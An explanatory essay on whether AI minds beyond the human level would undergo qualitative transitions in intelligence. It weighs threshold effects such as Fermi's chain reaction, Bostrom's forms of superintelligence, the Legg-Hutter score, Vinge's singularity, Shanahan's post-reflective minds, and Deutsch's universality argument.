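# Predicting qualitative changes in intelligence beyond the human level

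## What a qualitative transition is and what predicting one would mean

A qualitative transition in intelligence is a change that lets a mind do or understand kinds of things it could not in practice have reached with any amount of its earlier ability. The usual example is the gap between humans and the other apes. Chimpanzees make tools and solve puzzles, but no amount of chimpanzee effort would produce a lunar landing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2009 essay *Superintelligence* (not the later book of the same title), attributed humanity's dominant position on Earth to the ingenuity of human brains. He added that machines might one day have better mental architectures and ways of learning than people. He thought these "qualitative" advantages were harder to predict than gains in speed or memory, and might matter more.

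Would minds more capable than ours go through further transitions like the one that separated us from the apes? Could anyone predict whether or when these would happen, and what form they would take? AI development has made these questions somewhat urgent. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations and ask what would come after it.

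### Three things that people call a phase change

In physics, ice undergoes a phase change when it warms by one more degree and becomes water. Writers on intelligence use the same term for at least three different things.

One kind of qualitative transition is a *threshold effect*, in which a small, smooth change in an underlying quantity produces a large change in outcome. A mind's achievements change abruptly, though the way it works may hardly change. For example, a trading firm can go from steady losses to dominating its market when its forecasts go from slightly worse than its rivals' to slightly better, even if it has no new ideas.

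People also use the phrase for a new ability that appears as a system grows. AI researchers call an ability *emergent* when smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and it seems to appear suddenly. Such an ability can be as simple as three-digit addition, and people can usually name it and write a test for it before any machine has it.

In the most radical sense, a qualitative transition makes possible concepts or lines of reasoning that lesser minds cannot follow, however long they try and however well someone teaches them. For example, a dog could not learn algebra even if it had more time.

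Evidence about one of these can easily mislead us about another. A smooth curve of test scores is weak evidence that no thoughts are closed to us, since the test writers could only include questions they understood. A dramatic change in the world, such as one company's AI overtaking all the others, may involve no new kind of thought. A thought closed to lesser minds always counts as a qualitative transition. Threshold effects and emergent abilities count only when the earlier mind could not have achieved the same result with more time, effort or copies of itself.

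### A threshold that physicists saw coming

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill us all. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the book's website, they use nuclear fission to explain threshold effects. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Physicists track this process with the multiplication factor, k, which the University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor* defines as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one.

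Suppose a single neutron starts a chain reaction in which each neutron produces k neutrons on average in the next generation. The average total is 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k) as long as k is below 1. The total is 10 neutrons at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99, and 1,000 at 0.999. From k = 1 onward, the sum grows without limit. *Subcritical Multiplication Factor*, from a US Department of Energy handbook for reactor operators, applies the same formula to a reactor with a steady source. If the source adds 100 neutrons per generation at k = 0.6, the level settles at 250 after about ten generations. The neutrons themselves don't change as k passes 1, but a little more of the same material makes the reaction run away instead of dying out.

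The builders of the first reactor had to find this threshold without stumbling over it. Enrico Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, described how his team stacked layers of graphite and uranium into a "pile" in the autumn of 1942. Every night they left an indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. A selection of their readings:

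| Layers built | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Effective radius squared ÷ activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | grows without limit | – |

The activity rose slowly at first and then very steeply, while the ratio in the last column fell much more gradually. Fermi knew from theory that this ratio would reach zero exactly at the critical point, so he could plot it against the number of layers and extrapolate. Early estimates were rough. A straight line through the readings at layers 15 and 36 reaches zero near layer 49. A line through layers 51 and 54 reaches it near layer 56, which is where Fermi put the critical point. The team stopped at layer 57, with k at about 1.0006.

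Earlier estimates, calculated from tests of the pile's parts, had been less accurate. Physicists had tested the different uranium and graphite lattices separately and estimated k from the results, but according to the U.S. Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), the pile reached critical size at only three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. The later forecast was accurate because physicists took measurements close to the threshold and knew which quantity mattered and what formula related it to the outcome.

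Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we have nothing like this for minds. Nobody knows which change in our ancestors' brains made the difference, so nobody can tell how close a current AI is to the same threshold. The fission example shows that smooth causes can have abrupt effects, but it cannot establish that intelligence has a quantity analogous to k. It is also a slightly odd illustration of unpredictability, because Fermi predicted the threshold.

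### Faster, more numerous or better

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguishes three ways for a mind to be superintelligent, meaning that it greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain of interest.

A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) repeats Bostrom's example of a software copy of a human brain that runs ten thousand times faster than the original. The copy could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and a dropped teacup would seem to it to take hours to fall.

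A *collective superintelligence* is a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many general domains, according to the version of Bostrom's definition in the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*. No such system exists yet. The closest is a large corporation, the example AISafety.info discusses in *are corporations superintelligent*. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone because the work divides into human-sized pieces that people can do in parallel, but it cannot write an operating system in one minute, however many programmers it hires.

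A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in a qualitative sense. One of Bostrom's examples, reported in Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, is animals that never acquire human cognitive skills even when people train them intensively. In another example, from AISafety.info, ten thousand average physicists work together to invent general relativity and probably fail, though Einstein succeeded. Nobody has run that experiment, so the example is better as an illustration of the concept than as evidence for it.

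Of the three forms, quality bears most directly on qualitative transitions. A chimpanzee sped up ten thousand times would presumably still not write the thesis. But the boundary between quality and speed is less firm than this suggests, because a person with unlimited paper and patience could in principle work through any computer program by hand, including a superintelligent one. Whether quality is more than speed then depends on how much it matters that no one could do this in practice. The three forms can also give rise to one another. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains his distinction between *direct reach*, the tasks a system can do as it stands, and *indirect reach*, which also includes what it could do by first building another kind of system. The three forms differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, since a fast enough or large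 enough population of ordinary minds could eventually design a better mind.

### AGI, ASI and a score for general intelligence

Genewein and colleagues define *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, as a system that performs at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Current models already beat people at many things, so the first AGI will be superhuman at some tasks. *ASI*, artificial superintelligence, is their term for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. A program that excels in only one domain, as AlphaGo does at the board game Go, is not ASI.

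Genewein and colleagues set a very high bar for ASI. It would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time. They restrict the technology because the experts could otherwise build an ASI to solve the problem. But they also allow a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. A system could therefore qualify as ASI through speed and numbers, even if a patient human could follow all of its thinking. So the arrival of ASI and a qualitative transition are separate events, though one might well bring about the other.

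Behind these loose definitions stands a mathematical one, which two members of the same team had proposed almost twenty years earlier. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned that into a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could describe. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a chess game or a coin-guessing bet. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment of 10 bits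 has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits has a weight of roughly a millionth.

Some such weighting is unavoidable, since an average over infinitely many environments can't count them all equally. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The resulting scores match intuition fairly well. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low because it only plays chess. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher because it gets a little reward in almost every environment. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run, scores highest.

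The score also measures something close to quality in Bostrom's sense, as Sotala observes. In Legg and Hutter's setup, the agent and the environment take turns, and the agent can take as long as it needs on each turn. A mind that made the same choices ten thousand times faster would therefore get the same score.

Genewein and colleagues say that the score rises smoothly with computing power, given ideal algorithms, while the abilities of a real system on particular tasks can be jagged. Both can be true because a single task may add very little to the score. Take a task that needs 100 bits to describe (the rules of chess surely need more). If an agent goes from complete failure at this task to perfection, its score rises by at most 2^(−100), a number with thirty zeros after the decimal point, which is too small to see on a graph. Similarly, a country's national income hardly changes when one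 small firm goes bankrupt, even though the people who worked there lose their jobs.

The smoothness depends on the proviso about ideal algorithms, which makes it less reassuring. Legg and Hutter describe an agent whose table does not include its own previous action. In a game that rewards the player for switching between "up" and "down", this agent can never learn to alternate, but it could if its memory were one step longer. Because the game is simple, it counts heavily toward the score, so an upgrade of this sort would produce a visible jump in the score as well as in the ability.

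The score also depends on the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. If half of the total weight were on one task, the score would jump when a system learned to do that task. No one can check the curve directly, because no program can compute K exactly. The Legg-Hutter score defines "more intelligent in general" precisely, but it does not determine which abilities will arrive next or how abruptly.

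### What "predictable" could mean

Predicting a transition involves four questions that need separate answers: whether it will occur, when, what kind it will be, and what consequences it will have. Calling a transition unpredictable is vague unless we specify which of these questions we cannot answer.

Fermi's team could answer all four questions, each on different grounds. Tests of the lattices had given a k above 1 for a pile of infinite size, so a large enough pile was bound to go critical. The team used foil readings to predict at which layer this would happen. They knew the kind of change in advance because the physics is the same on both sides of the threshold. To predict the consequences, they also needed to know that fission releases a small share of its neutrons late, a fact that is not in the formula for k. Because of this delay, the intensity doubled only about once a minute with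 every control strip out, slowly enough for an operator to steady it by hand.

With minds, a forecaster may know some of the answers but not others. They might have good reason to expect a transition eventually but no idea in which decade. One reason, according to Genewein and colleagues, is that computing power has grown steadily enough to extrapolate, but it is much harder to say how that power turns into abilities. If AI speeds up research while each new discovery takes more effort than the last, the outcome depends on the difference between two growth rates, and nobody can measure that difference reliably early in the process. The reverse is also common. An AI company knows when it will finish training its next model, but often doesn't know what the model will be able to do.

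Predicting what kind of change will occur is hardest when the change involves thoughts that less intelligent minds can't have, because a forecaster who could fully describe such a thought would already be having it. The consequences of these thoughts may be easier to predict. For example, a dog can learn that a car ride ends at the vet's without understanding what a vet is for.

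## The case that further transitions are likely and unforeseeable

Several writers think that minds beyond ours would go through further transitions, and that nobody can say in advance what these will be. Each of them supplies part of the argument. In its strongest form, it runs:

1. Human minds occupy one small region in the space of possible minds.
2. Nothing we know of marks that region as the top.
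3. The one transition we know of, from other apes to us, remains a mystery even in hindsight.
4. We should therefore expect more transitions, of kinds we cannot name.

### One dot on a large map

In *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan credits the philosopher Aaron Sloman with first posing, in 1984, the challenge of describing the "space of possible minds". The human mind is one design among many in this space. Yudkowsky maps the space in his essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. On his map, all of humanity fits inside a tiny dot, since members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much from one another. Around the dot is a region of minds smarter than us but still recognisably people. A wider region holds whatever those minds might grow into, and beyond it are all other possible minds. He writes that two AI designs might have less in common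 than a person has with a petunia.

Yudkowsky considers only the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits, which is about 125 gigabytes. Each bit doubles the number of possible specifications, so there are up to 2^1,000,000,000,000 of these minds, a number about 300 billion digits long. Any one of them could disprove a claim that all minds have some property, or prove a claim that at least one does. He therefore advises against saying that all minds do something or that none do.

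The map shows that minds could vary enormously, but the argument depends on how much they vary in what they can achieve. Most strings of a trillion bits describe nothing that thinks, and many of the rest would differ only trivially, such as in which songs they remember. Shanahan suspects that very capable minds have much in common. Creative, open-ended thought may need a huge number of parallel processes that compete, combine, and can all work on one problem at once. The human brain works roughly like this. If every very capable mind must work this way, a superintelligence might be closer to the human dot than the map suggests. Shanahan calls this plausible, but nobody has shown it to be true.

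### Whether the human level is the top

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares both work, argues in *The Problem* (2024) that capabilities have no ceiling at the human level. Humans are a young species, and evolution has only begun to explore the possible designs for general minds. Evolution also faced constraints unrelated to thinking. For example, a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which can widen only so far before it interferes with walking upright. By contrast, engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI also points to Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

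Yudkowsky (2013) also argues, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, that AI would stall at our level only if improving a mind became much harder just beyond it, and he knows of no reason why it would. Psychology gives some reason to expect the opposite. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and the brains we use to program computers evolved largely to outwit other people.

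All of this makes it very likely that minds could be faster than ours, with better memories and fewer mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence that new kinds of thought are possible. We could still follow the reasoning of a person who never forgot anything and multiplied flawlessly. Finding a problem that our minds can't grasp at all would help show that there can be a higher kind of intelligence than ours.

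The philosopher Colin McGinn uses the term *cognitive closure* for a mind's inability to grasp some problem because of the way it forms concepts, much as a dog cannot grasp algebra. In his 1991 book *The Problem of Consciousness*, which Shanahan quotes, he holds that consciousness is such a problem for humans. He thinks some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that we are "cut off by our very cognitive constitution" from understanding it. He later added that philosophers keep returning to the same unsatisfactory answers, whereas one would expect them to discard the bad theories and converge.

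That record is weak evidence, because humans sometimes solve problems that have been open for centuries. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after more than 350 years. A question can also stay open because it is confused. Shanahan thinks this is true of consciousness, and that we have the concepts we need but also an ingrained habit of assuming that there must be a fact about what consciousness "is". Even if McGinn is right that the problem is closed to us, it might be closed to every other mind too. But his claim is still relevant, since one confirmed case of a problem that is closed to us but not to some other mind would show that human intelligence is not the highest possible level.

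### Whether more minds could do the work of better ones

A better mind marks no qualitative transition if enough ordinary ones could do its work. Yudkowsky has an argument that they often could not. Suppose we have a fixed amount of computing power to spend on minds. We could run more of them, run them faster, make them larger or design them better. He ranks the returns like this:

quantity < (size, speed) < quality

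Speed beats quantity because some steps have to wait for others. If a proof has a thousand steps that each take a day and depend on the one before, ten people need a thousand days, while one person who thinks ten times faster needs a hundred. A fast processor can also do the work of several slow ones by switching between their tasks, but the reverse isn't always possible.

Yudkowsky ranks size above quantity for a similar reason. If we split one processor into ten parts that can exchange only a little information, the parts can never do better than the original, and on many problems they do considerably worse. He guesses that ten times as many researchers with brains a fifth of the size would be a net loss on most intellectual problems.

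He uses computer chess to illustrate the effect of design. Deep Blue ran at 11.8 billion operations per second and had a rating of around 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion operations per second. If both ratings are on the same scale, Deep Rybka 3 should take about 95% of the points in a match against Deep Blue, with a fifth of the computing power. He also observes that no number of chimpanzees can match one person's intellectual output, and that the dominant species on Earth is not the one with the fastest neurons.

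Yudkowsky's best test of quantity is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played against "the World" over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part. About 5,000 voted on a typical move, and several strong young players coordinated them. Kasparov won after four months, but the World played far better than its best individual members could have, and Kasparov said he had never worked so hard on a game. Yudkowsky learned afterwards that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' forum, and he admits that this substantially weakens the evidence.

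Yudkowsky offers the ranking with what he calls "considerable handwaving", as part of a dispute with the economist Robin Hanson over the value of simply copying minds. The chess programs show that better design can make up for a lot of hardware, but they aren't an example of a transition, because Deep Blue could have closed the gap with enough extra hardware. By Yudkowsky's own account, multiplying a chess program's computing power by a given factor adds a roughly constant amount to its rating. The chimpanzees are therefore the only example in which quantity seems to fail completely, and the case for a further transition of that kind rests mostly on them.

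### A transition that nobody can explain

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares list several possible explanations for what set our ancestors apart. It may have been communication, the ability to grasp abstract ideas that made communication so valuable, something nobody has thought of, or a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough before any of them was useful. Without knowing which, they can't say what would take an AI across a similar threshold. It might take a model three or four times larger, or a new architecture and another decade of research.

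The thresholds that mattered for humans may not be the ones that matter for AI. Language and science transformed human life when they arrived, but AI models had some knowledge of both from the start. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs may instead be missing things that humans always had, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning. Once developers supply the last missing piece, something might "click". Another possible threshold is the point at which AIs can build smarter AIs, which then build smarter ones still, and there could be a dozen others.

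Size alone looks less likely to produce another transition than the comparison with chimpanzees suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares put GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and cite an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, released four years later. That is roughly a thousandfold increase, or five fourfold increases, each at least as large in proportion as the step from a chimpanzee's brain to ours. The models improved greatly, but Yudkowsky and Soares judge that AI has not yet got "all the way". Parameters are not neurons, so the comparison can't rule out a threshold a little further up, but it does suggest that we shouldn't expect one at every fourfold increase.

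The list of missing pieces also supports a narrower conclusion than the argument needs. It includes long-term memory and lifelong learning, which people already have. An AI that gained these abilities might improve abruptly, but because we already know what the abilities are, this would be a threshold effect with an unknown date rather than a transition of a kind we cannot name.

Perhaps the human transition could only happen once. Other animals pass on little of what they learn, whereas people build on the knowledge of earlier generations. In Yudkowsky's illustration of this objection, going from passing on nothing to passing on 1% might multiply a species' achievements enormously, while going from 1% to 99% might add much less. A thousand individuals who share a little could then achieve more than a hundred million who share nothing, but a thousand who share everything might achieve less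 than a hundred million who share a little. If so, superintelligences that shared knowledge telepathically would not leave us behind as we left chimpanzees behind.

He replies that this would have to be true of every important threshold. He accepts that our ancestors crossed some, but he doubts that such a young species is 99% of the way past them rather than 10%, or 0.03%. He is "extremely skeptical" that none lie ahead, since he can already see abilities that people lack. We can't expand onto new hardware, rewrite our own source code, or carry out a billion steps of reasoning in a row without a mistake. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who says that the big gains are all behind us. But again, these are all abilities we can already name, so they don't show that further transitions are unforeseeable.

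### Vinge's wall

The claim that we cannot foresee what is coming owes most to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded". He thought writers of technically careful science fiction had noticed the problem first, because their job was to work out in detail what technology might do. They had once been able to set the unknowable millions of years away, but now they felt an "opaque wall across the future" close ahead.

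Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A *weakly superhuman* mind is only faster than ours, like Bostrom's speed superintelligence. A *strongly superhuman* mind differs from ours in more than speed. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of doggy living. He allowed that it might if someone cleverly rewired it first. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence imagined the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow.

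He predicted more than his metaphor of a wall implies. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. One sign that it was not going to happen, he said, would be that progress in computer hardware levelled off because people could no longer manage the complexity of the design work. He even suggested that strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and could copy and merge pieces of themselves. So of the four things one might predict about a transition, he had a view on whether and when it would happen, and some guesses about what kind it would be. He was least willing to describe its consequences, for which his only analogy was the rise of humankind. It is hard to see how he could make these guesses if he had discarded all his models.

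Yudkowsky argues, more exactly, that we can't predict a smarter mind's individual actions but may be able to predict their outcome. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, or they would have been at least as good at chess as it was. But they could foresee that it would win. Similarly, if a friend drives you to the airport in a foreign city, you can't predict the turns, but you know you will end up at the airport.

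Both examples depend on knowing the goal, such as checkmate, and knowing that someone can reach it. With a new kind of thought, we may know neither. People in the eleventh century could not have predicted spaceflight by asking what a very clever person would want, because they had no idea that it was possible. So Vinge's limit is severe for inventions that depend on ideas we don't have, and much milder when a smarter mind pursues a goal we understand by means we know to exist.

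### Shanahan's attempt to describe a mind beyond ours

Shanahan is one of the very few people who have tried to describe a particular kind of mind qualitatively beyond the human level. He sets aside any AI made by speeding up, enlarging or copying a human-level one, and looks for a flaw in human thinking that none of these changes would remove. He settles on our habit of treating the self as separate from the world.

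He describes a series of stages. Infants and many animals do not distinguish between how things seem and how they are. A *pre-reflective* mind does, so it can test hypotheses and knows that it might be wrong. A *reflective* mind wonders whether everything might be an illusion, as Descartes did. It concludes that it can be certain only of its own thinking, and then struggles to explain how this private self relates to a physical brain. A *post-reflective* mind has passed through the reflective stage and no longer feels drawn to the question. If someone offered to upload your mind to a computer, you would badly want to know whether you would survive, but a post-reflective mind would not think there was any fact to find out.

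Shanahan finds hints of this condition in the later philosophy of Ludwig Wittgenstein and in Zen Buddhism. He thinks people find it very hard to reach because our brains evolved to protect one body and its offspring. An AI need not have that history. To show how it might differ, he adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Campbell about creatures that often split in two, with each half keeping all the memories, and often merge again. Shanahan's version leaves enough time between these events for a connected train of thought. The creatures could do science, and they would eventually wonder whether their senses deceived them. But they would conclude only that there is thought, not, as Descartes did, "I think, therefore I am". Software could split and merge more easily than animals because digital memories are easier to copy and join.

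This is an achievement as a description. Vinge had asked what happens when minds can copy and merge pieces of themselves, and Shanahan works out an answer from how such minds would be built. It is more doubtful that he has described a qualitative transition. He says that the change is not tied to any level of intelligence, that a human-level AI might manage it, and that a few people may have done so after decades of mental training. The change he describes is mostly freedom from a certain kind of confusion and worry, and he names no scientific or mathematical problem that a post-reflective mind could solve and we could not.

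Shanahan also argues that these stages are the only path through the space of possible minds, because any sufficiently reflective conscious being would want to be free of suffering and would see the stages as the way to become so. Yudkowsky warns against this sort of claim about all minds. If it were true, it would make a long series of transitions less likely, because a post-reflective AI might not want to build a successor. Shanahan does not offer the claim as a forecast, and he concedes that we may lack the concepts to understand the alternatives.

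His example stays within human understanding, but so would any example written for human readers, whether or not there are thoughts closed to us.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The premises are mostly about what we don't know, and not knowing what a space contains isn't evidence that it contains transitions. The number of possible minds isn't evidence either, just as there are infinitely many fractions but none that gives exactly 2 when squared. Yudkowsky's rule in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* allows for such gaps, since he says only that some possible mind has almost any "logically consistent" property we imagine. If human minds can already understand everything that can be understood, a claim known as universality, then a mind with thoughts forever closed to us is as impossible as a fraction whose square is 2. Counting possible designs can't tell us whether such a mind is impossible.

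Minds that differ from ours in kind could easily be possible without the AIs that people build ever going through another transition. Such minds are possible if even one of those trillion-bit specifications describes one. For another transition to happen, developers or their AIs must also find such a design and have the means to run it.

The human transition is limited evidence that further transitions are likely, because it is a single case and subject to a selection effect. Only creatures that have made this transition can ask how common transitions are, so we would find one in our past whether many are possible or only that one.

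Yudkowsky's argument from "returns on unknown unknowns" could bridge the gap. The world probably contains opportunities and pitfalls that we don't know about. A smarter mind would look for the opportunities and avoid the pitfalls, so our ignorance should raise our estimate of what it could do, not just make the estimate less certain. This is sound as far as it goes, but we can't use it to work out how many opportunities remain or whether finding them takes a new kind of thought. Yudkowsky also sees a deeper problem, which is that the argument seems impossible to defeat. If it is, people would find it just as convincing in a world with nothing left to discover, and he says he doesn't know how they could find out that they lived in one.

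Defenders of the argument can make the good reply that "no further transitions" is also a sweeping claim about the space. To expect none, we would need a reason why the last important threshold should lie between chimpanzees and us. Universality would be such a reason, if someone could establish it. Without one, the human level is an arbitrary place for the series to stop. Yudkowsky lists "Is human intelligence the limit of the possible?" among the questions on which he has an opinion but would value a more formal argument.

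The reply shifts the burden of proof, but it doesn't give us a probability. Suppose we know nothing and treat each possibility as equally likely. If the possibilities are "none" and "at least one", we give a further transition a 50% chance. If they are "none", "one", "two" and "three", we give it a 75% chance. We have no reason to prefer either list, so we need some other kind of evidence to call a further transition likely.

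AIs can already copy themselves exactly, and future ones may rewrite their own code or reason without error for far longer than any person could. These are specific reasons to expect that minds will one day do things that no practical number of people could do, so further transitions in achievement are fairly likely. But they are reasons because we can say what the new abilities would be. For thoughts that we could never follow, we have McGinn's disputed example and the analogy with the dog, which are enough to keep the possibility open but not to call it probable.

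## The case that no new kind of cognition lies beyond ours

Some people conclude, from two very different arguments, that AI will never have a kind of thought that humans lack. Supporters of universality hold that people can already understand anything that any mind could understand, given enough time and memory. The abstraction barrier is the hypothesis that an AI that learns from human work can't get beyond human concepts. A flaw in one argument wouldn't weaken the other, because only the first depends on how much people can understand.

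### Universality

The best-known defender of universality is David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing. In the *David Deutsch* episode of his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch why he expects AIs to be fundamentally no more intelligent than humans. Deutsch gave one argument about hardware and another about ideas.

A computer is universal if it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that even a very simple machine can do this, and Deutsch holds that the brain can too. If he is right, no other being could run a program that our brains could not run in principle, and our hardware limits us only in speed and memory. Deutsch thinks we can extend both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking.

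Deutsch's argument about ideas responds to people like the astronomer Martin Rees. According to Deutsch, Rees believes that aliens might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that we can't, just as apes can't understand quantum mechanics. The aliens' brains would have special hardware for these concepts, and no amount of extra memory would give us that hardware. Deutsch replies that special hardware can only be another computer. Suppose someone is born without the part of the brain that produces love, or mathematical insight. In other people, this part communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that computed the same signals and adjusted the same chemicals would let the person feel love or have mathematical insight. An implant could give us the aliens' concepts in the same way.

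The hardware argument applies equally well to apes, as Deutsch accepts. He guesses that an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone rewired its neurons in the right way, even though it has far less memory than we do. Apes and people must then differ mainly in their programs, and this difference is large enough that only people do physics. If a better program made such a difference once, we need a reason beyond the hardware argument to think that it couldn't happen again.

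Deutsch's reason is that people are *universal explainers*, able to explain anything that can be explained. He doesn't think animals have a lesser version of this ability. A wolf chasing a rabbit through an unfamiliar forest does something extremely sophisticated, but its genes supply the program, and another wolf would do the same. No wolf can tell a scary story around a campfire, though that takes much less sophisticated programming than the chase. A dog stuck in a bush just shakes itself, because it has no concept of making things briefly worse to get out.

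When Patel asked what could falsify the idea that all interesting problems are solvable, Deutsch conceded that "this is a philosophical theory and could not be proved wrong by experiment". He defends it by asking his opponents to explain why a problem would be forever beyond us. Without an explanation, he argues, their claim is no better than the claim that a robot replaced your friend a minute ago. He accepts limits that have been explained, such as the proven undecidability of some mathematical questions. But no mind can decide those questions, so they give no other mind an advantage over us. Even if a law of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, he says, we could still write the function down and study its properties.

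It is fair to ask for reasons to think a further kind of cognition exists, but a mind that lacked a concept would struggle to explain what it was missing, just as the dog can't tell us why it is stuck in the bush. Deutsch would answer that dogs explain nothing at all, and that a mind that can explain some things can go on to explain the rest. This may be true, but nobody has proved it the way Turing proved his result about computers, and the fact that people can explain a great deal doesn't show that they can explain everything.

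Patel also doubted that all people are universal explainers. By his figures, more than a fifth of American adults can't perform tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and he asked whether they could ever explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that anyone without brain damage could, but they would first have to want to and then absorb much of an unfamiliar culture. When they had to emigrate, some of his own relatives quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Patel replied that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, which suggests that something other than culture affects the scores. Deutsch suspected that adults treat such twins alike in some way that no one has measured. Whoever is right, what a person's brain could learn in principle may not predict what that person will actually learn.

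### Whether finite minds can be universal

A truly universal computer needs unlimited memory, which no brain has. The main objection to universality is that, for a mind with limited memory and lifespan, a big enough difference in quantity works like a difference in kind.

Deutsch mentions the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 30 cities, there are about 4 × 10^30 possible trips. A computer checking a billion trips per second would need about ten thousand times the age of the universe. But mathematicians have found the shortest trip through thousands of cities by using much better methods than checking every trip. In theory, a mind with such a method is only faster than a mind without one, but in practice the slower mind never finishes.

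Quantum computing, Deutsch's own field, provides an even better example. A quantum computer can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't compute eventually, but a large enough one could find the prime factors of a 600-digit number in a practical amount of time, which an ordinary computer using the best published methods could not do. Similarly, a person working through an AI's program by hand, at one step per second, would need about 30 million years to do what a chip that performs a million billion steps per second does in one second.

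Deutsch answers that people can extend their speed and memory with tools, as they have done for centuries with pencil and paper and now do with computers. This is true, but it leaves open whether the person would understand the result. The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding, using the example of a person who knows no Chinese but replies perfectly to Chinese messages by following written rules. Even if the person and the rules together understand Chinese, the person alone does not. Similarly, a person who used a computer to check a superintelligence's reasoning line by line might confirm that every line was correct and still not understand why the reasoning as a whole worked.

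If surgeons slowly added memory to your brain, and it felt like part of your mind, you might come to understand anything. But you would have a different mind, and you might be unable to explain your new thoughts to anyone without the added memory. A five-year-old can learn the rules of simple logic and may grow up to design computer chips, but no chip designer could explain the job to a five-year-old. Patel also doubted that we can expand the brain as easily as Deutsch suggests. We can't wipe it and load a new program, as we can with a computer, so some of our habits of thought may be permanent.

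If Deutsch is right, universality rules out thoughts we could never have, however much we extended our abilities. It still allows a qualitative transition, since the change from human minds to a mind that did in one second what would take us 30 million years would easily qualify.

### A step that a species takes only once

The writer Magnus Vinding makes a more modest case in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, one that doesn't assume people can understand everything. He objects to the idea that AI will be to us as we are to chimpanzees. Humans have a symbolic language in which they can discuss the history of life or the limits of space travel, and chimpanzees have none. Humans also improve on their ancestors' inventions, which no other animal does. Vinding calls these steps from zero to one, which a species can take only once, even if it keeps getting better at language and technology afterward.

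Vinding doesn't think a new kind of brain was enough to bring about this change. Early humans could presumably have learned physics if anyone had been there to teach it, so he places most of the change in the thousands of years since then, as culture accumulated. He therefore warns against expecting better "brain innovations" in a single machine to achieve alone what our ancestors needed a whole culture to achieve.

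Vinding's argument is stronger against a change from better brains than against one from better ways of sharing knowledge. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIs can copy their memories perfectly and share what they have learned in bulk, while people are limited to speech and writing. Vinding would probably call this a quantitative improvement, as he does with larger libraries and energy supplies. But if culture made the difference between early humans and us, a far faster culture might well produce another such change.

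Yudkowsky answers the idea of a one-time transition by saying that other thresholds may still lie ahead, and the same answer applies here. Before writing was invented, someone might have argued correctly that a species can go from no language to language only once, but that would not have ruled out the later invention of writing.

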